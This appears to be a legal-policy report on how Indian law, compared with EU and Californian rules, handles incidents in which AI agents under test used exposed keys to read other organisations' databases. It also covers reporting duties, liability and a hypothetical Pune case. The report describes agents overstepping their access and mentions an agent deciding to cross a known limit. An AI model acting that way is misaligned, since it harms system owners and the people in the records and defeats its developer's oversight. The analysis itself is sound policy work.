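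CERT-In used this power to issue its Directions of 28 April 2022. Companies and government organisations must report certain incidents within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to systems or data, data breaches and data leaks. An agent that reads a company's records with a misplaced access key therefore causes a reportable incident, even if it changes nothing.

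An organisation doesn't miss the reporting deadline for an incident it never notices. This is hard to avoid, because nobody can report what they don't know about, but it means that a company that never checks its logs has fewer reports to file than one that checks them every day.

The Directions partly make up for this by requiring organisations to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days, twice the period Mandiant described as standard. On 15 October, an organisation that followed the rule would have had logs going back to 18 April. That might still not have covered the oldest cases, since the first of Anthropic's known intrusions also dates from April. The Directions also don't specify whether a company must log every database read, the entry that would matter most here.

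On 4 November CERT-In issued guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. Government and private organisations must report all AI-related security incidents to the agency within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). They must also keep audit logs for 180 days and classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, depending partly on how independently it makes decisions and how sensitive its data is.

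These guidelines are a weak substitute for the missing duty on AI companies. CERT-In did not state their legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out. The six-hour and 180-day periods both match the 2022 Directions, so CERT-In was probably restating existing duties. The guidelines are also about auditing an organisation's own AI systems, so a developer whose agent had got into someone else's database could argue that "AI-related security incident" means an attack on the developer's system, not one by it.

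### Whether the Directions cover a foreign AI company

The wording of the Directions gives some support for applying them to foreign developers. Any company that notices a listed incident must report it, and nothing expressly limits this duty to the company whose system an intruder entered. CERT-In wrote in its published answers to questions about the Directions that when an incident affects several parties, any of them that notices it must report it. It also wrote that companies with no physical presence in India must comply if they serve users there, as most large AI companies do. On this reading, a developer has six hours to report after its reviewer finds a login to an Indian system in a transcript.

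There are also good arguments against this reading. CERT-In's older rules from 2013 refer to organisations "affected by" incidents, which suggests they mean victims. A provider could argue that a research run in California has nothing to do with the chatbot it sells in India. The Act's rule on foreign offences requires conduct involving a computer in India, which a failure to report from abroad does not clearly meet. CERT-In itself called the disclosures voluntary, and if it had believed it was entitled to them within six hours, it would have had good reason to say so. But "voluntary" may only describe how the reports arrived, and it doesn't settle what the law means.

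The dispute over whether AI services count as intermediaries matters less here, because the Directions also cover ordinary companies. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says the government told Parliament on 29 July that a service's status depends on what it does. Intermediary status would also do little to protect a provider, because its exemption covers liability for other people's content, not for what the provider's own agent does.

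Even if the Directions apply, enforcing them abroad could be difficult. India has had this problem with VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through a remote server. The country's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, acknowledged in July that many VPN providers don't register in India and offer their services from elsewhere (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Large AI companies would probably be more cooperative, because they want Indian business customers and some have opened offices in the country.

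CERT-In's power to demand information is probably more useful than the six-hour rule. The power covers "any other person", so the agency could ask a provider for transcripts, test dates and proof that it has deleted any copied records, without first showing that the provider had missed a deadline. Enforcement abroad would be just as uncertain. The agency also has to know whom to ask, so the power is of little use until a provider comes forward or a victim traces the intruder.

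### Liability for the access itself

Under section 43 of the IT Act, a person who enters a computer or copies data from it without permission from its owner or the person in charge of it must compensate those affected. The section does not require bad intent for simple access or copying, so a developer that never meant its agent to enter the system could still be liable. An exposed key does not count as permission, because the owner did not mean to let anyone in.

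The word "person" is more of an obstacle. An AI agent isn't a person in Indian law, so the victim has to show that the developer entered the system by means of the agent. Section 11 of the Act offers an analogy, because it attributes an electronic record sent by an automatic system to whoever programmed the system or had it programmed. The developer could reply that it gave the agent a different task. But the developer also ran the agent and connected it to the internet, so a court would probably hold the developer responsible.

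Responsibility is less clear when several companies are involved, as when Anthropic and an outside partner ran hacking tests together. On 30 October the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a discussion paper on who is liable when agents act independently. According to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), the paper applies existing legal doctrines to systems with several suppliers and is open for industry comment. It may influence contracts, but it doesn't bind courts.

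A victim can bring a claim of up to five crore rupees (50 million) before an adjudicating officer, usually a senior state official, or a larger claim in a civil court. If an agent only read a few records, the provable loss may be little more than the cost of investigating the access and replacing the key. The victim also needs to know that the access happened and whose agent it was, so the dispute over naming the companies can affect whether a victim is able to claim.

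Section 66 makes the same acts a crime if the person commits them "dishonestly or fraudulently". The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of 500,000 rupees. Dishonesty means intending a wrongful gain for one person or a wrongful loss to another. The criminals who stole from Indian lenders would easily meet this test. CERT-In published nothing to suggest that any AI company met it, and carelessness alone isn't enough. A transcript might show that an agent recognised a limit and decided to cross it, but the agent's reasoning is not evidence that its developer intended the intrusion.

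Section 75 extends the Act to people of any nationality who act outside India, if their conduct involves a computer located in India. The Act therefore covers an American company whose agent reads a database in Mumbai. The claim is much weaker if the Indian victim keeps the same database in Singapore, though the victim might argue that the agent also used one of the victim's computers in India. CERT-In did not say where the victims' servers were.

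| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 43 | Access or copying without permission | None required for access or copying | Compensation to those affected |
| Section 66 | The same acts | Dishonest or fraudulent | Up to three years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Section 70B(7) | Failing to give CERT-In information or follow its directions | None stated | Up to one year in prison, a fine, or both |
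| Section 75 | Acts outside India involving a computer in India | Depends on the provision in question | Extends the Act's reach; creates no separate offence |

### Breach notices to the people in the records

Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must notify both the Data Protection Board, a new regulator, and every affected person of a breach. That duty would have mattered a great deal to the people whose data the agents read. Unauthorised reading counts as a breach if it compromises the confidentiality of the data, however few records are involved.

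Under the rules the government published in November 2025, an organisation must notify the people affected by a breach without delay. It must also send the Board a first description without delay and a fuller report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The maximum penalty is 200 crore rupees (two billion) for failing to notify and 250 crore for failing to take reasonable security precautions.

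None of these duties was in force in October 2026. The government set up the Board at once but gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to prepare for most of the other provisions. The IT minister talked of shortening this period, but even a 12-month period would have ended in November 2026, after CERT-In's advisory.

Until the new duties start, people rely mainly on section 43A of the IT Act. It lets them claim compensation from a company whose negligent security caused a wrongful loss or gain, but only for sensitive data such as passwords and financial or medical details. It doesn't require the company to tell anyone about a breach. Banks and some other firms must report incidents to their own regulators, but in October 2026 no general Indian rule gave people a right to be told when their records were breached.

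The new Act may not cover the AI company either. It applies to processing outside India only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India, and a research run may have no such connection. From May 2027, the breached organisation will therefore have the clearest duty to notify people, once it knows about the breach.

### An invented case

Suppose a foreign AI company with no office in India gives an agent a research task. On 4 May 2026 the agent finds a database key in the public code of a furniture shop in Pune. It uses the key to read the names, addresses and orders of 40 customers on a server in Mumbai. The shop never notices. On 10 September the AI company finds the agent's login while reviewing old transcripts and works out whose server it was.

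If the developer says nothing, the shop's duty to report never begins, CERT-In learns nothing, and the key stays in the public code. The shop could in theory claim compensation, but it doesn't know that it has a claim.

Now suppose the developer tells CERT-In on 14 September, and CERT-In tells the shop at noon on 21 September. The shop then has until 6 p.m. to report the incident to CERT-In, even though CERT-In already knows about it. The report could still add information from the shop's own logs, which the shop must keep until 31 October.

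| Rule | The foreign developer | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Directions | Disputed; if they apply, it had six hours from 10 September | No duty to report until 21 September, then six hours |
| Section 43 | Probably owes compensation, because the server is in India | Can claim once it knows whose agent it was |
| Section 66 | No crime without dishonest or fraudulent intent | No liability; it is the victim |
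| Section 43A | Probably no liability | Probably none, because names, addresses and orders don't usually count as sensitive data |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Main duties not in force | Main duties not in force |

If the same events happened in 2027, with the data protection duties in force, the shop would also have to notify the 40 customers without delay and send the Board its fuller report by noon on 24 September. The customers would still hear about the access at least 140 days after it happened, and they would never hear about it if the developer did not disclose it.

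The law therefore gives the developer an incentive not to report. Unless the Directions bind the developer, it breaks no clear reporting rule by staying silent, while a report exposes it to a claim under section 43. The providers in the real cases came forward anyway. They may have wanted to be helpful, or feared that someone else would reveal the access first, as happened to OpenAI in July.

### What officials have said about a new law

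Krishnan said on 3 July that rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI, but added, "We may need to make a new law." According to Kumar, he gave no timeframe. Krishnan spoke less than two weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach, so the government had begun to reconsider whether existing laws were enough before most of the year's incidents became public.

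On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he wanted the paper to focus on safety and called for a "techno-legal solution", a combination of technology and regulation. He also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks.

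On 23 October, eight days after the advisory, Vaishnaw went further and told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts this with the government's statement to the upper house of parliament in December 2025 that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. Vaishnaw did not say what had changed his mind. He also urged the countries with the most advanced AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI.

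In mid-November the Gujarati news site Akila News (2026) reported that the paper could appear in December, with about 60 days for comment. It said the government was considering compulsory security testing before companies release very powerful models. The banking, stock market and telecoms regulators might set their own rules, and legislation could move forward in parliament's budget session early in 2027. The site did not name its source and stressed that nothing was final.

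The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). If the paper comes out at the end of December and the public has 60 days to reply, the consultation will close around the end of February. A bill in the budget session would then leave the ministry very little time to consider the replies.

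None of these statements included a commitment to make AI companies disclose incidents. Compulsory testing before release is a different measure, and on its own it could add to the problem, because the agents accessed Indian systems during research and evaluation. A testing rule would need conditions on how developers run the tests, for example on internet access and the review of transcripts.

### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

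Ravindran and Joshi have made the most developed Indian case for compulsory disclosure. In their 20 September article criticising the word "rogue", they called for independent checks of AI systems, access rules that vary with a system's power, and compulsory incident reporting. Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had chaired the committee that drafted the government's AI governance guidelines. He and Joshi still considered the guidelines thoughtfully written, but wanted experts whose daily work is to measure, monitor and inspect.

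After the advisory, Ravindran and Joshi argued that if only AI companies record such incidents, countries will depend on "corporate good faith for both detection and disclosure". They added that even perfect disclosure would not be a robust security strategy.

A reporting duty isn't enough, because punishing companies that hide incidents they have found may only discourage others from looking. Ravindran and Joshi note that OpenAI took about two months, and needed Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand the breach. A useful law would therefore also require developers to keep the transcripts of tests with internet access and search them regularly. Independent inspectors could then check whether the searches were adequate, although they would need access to records held abroad to inspect foreign developers.

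Goswamy treats the incidents as a matter for India and the United States together. One reason to do so is access to foreign records, since American authorities can compel an American company far more easily than CERT-In can. The two countries have a mutual legal assistance treaty, but it is for criminal matters, and the test cases probably weren't crimes under section 66. The two governments would need a separate arrangement for unintended incidents. That arrangement would help only if the providers are American, which CERT-In has not confirmed.

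The government's guidelines of November 2025 take the voluntary approach. They rely mainly on existing laws and industry regulators, while an IndiaAI Safety Institute works on testing and standards. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, defended much of this approach in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), published three weeks before the advisory. He called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer" and warned that a blanket AI law could burden start-ups that only build on foreign models.

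Mangalwedhe would keep rules voluntary for model developers and make them binding for those who use AI in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a frontier model or if a system deployed in India caused widespread harm. This scheme has a gap, because the agents in the test cases were under research and evaluation, so an organisation could be a victim without having deployed any AI.

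His concern about start-ups is reasonable, but a narrow duty could largely avoid the problem. It could apply only to developers that test agents with open internet access, and only when an agent enters someone else's system without permission. Such incidents were rare in Anthropic's review, so reporting them would add little work for a company that already checks its transcripts.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the AI testing company AiEnsured argued in the same article for "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay unsafe releases. He would leave low-risk uses under voluntary standards. His company could benefit from compulsory tests, but he is right that an industry body can't provide independent accountability.

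The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that several providers disclosed incidents although no rule clearly required it. But the public knows only about the companies that reported, and Google's months of silence about its own incident show that others may not come forward as readily. A compulsory rule could preserve some of the existing goodwill by reducing a company's liability when it reports promptly and helps the victim.

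### How EU and Californian rules would treat the Indian cases

The European Union and California already require some AI developers to report incidents, mainly serious ones. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

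A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2026.

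As CERT-In described them, the Indian cases would probably not have to be reported under the Act. Nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Reading personal data could breach rules protecting fundamental rights, but only breaches of EU law count, and EU law may not cover an Indian company's Indian customers. A company that follows the code might treat the access as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it within five days. The Act also largely exempts research and testing on models before their release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

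California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers cases in which loss of control over a model or theft of its weights causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage.

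Nothing CERT-In published about the test cases comes close to meeting these thresholds. The deception provision might apply if an agent had hidden its actions from its developer and this had materially increased catastrophic risk, but CERT-In reported no deception. Even the far more dramatic Hugging Face breach would be hard to fit into the Californian definition.

| | India's 2022 Directions | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 |
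|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies, service providers and government organisations; foreign AI developers uncertain | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Unauthorised access, data breach and other listed incidents | Serious harm of specified kinds | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception |
| Deadline | Six hours from noticing | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
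| Recipient | CERT-In | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services |
| Would the Indian test cases qualify? | Yes as incidents, but perhaps not for the provider | Probably not, though possibly under the code | Almost certainly not |

India's reporting rules have a broader trigger and a shorter deadline than those of the EU or California, but they have the least power to make the company that knows what happened report it. The EU and California put the duty on the developer but exempt most intrusions that cause no visible harm. Indian experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted rules specific to the country. There is a practical reason to agree on incident reporting, because a law copied from the EU or California would probably have left the disclosures to CERT-In voluntary.

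India could instead keep its broad trigger and apply it expressly to developers wherever they are based. Six hours may be too short for a developer to identify a system's owner from a transcript, but the data protection rules already offer a workable two-stage model. The developer could send a brief warning to both the system's owner and CERT-In without delay, and a fuller report within 72 hours.
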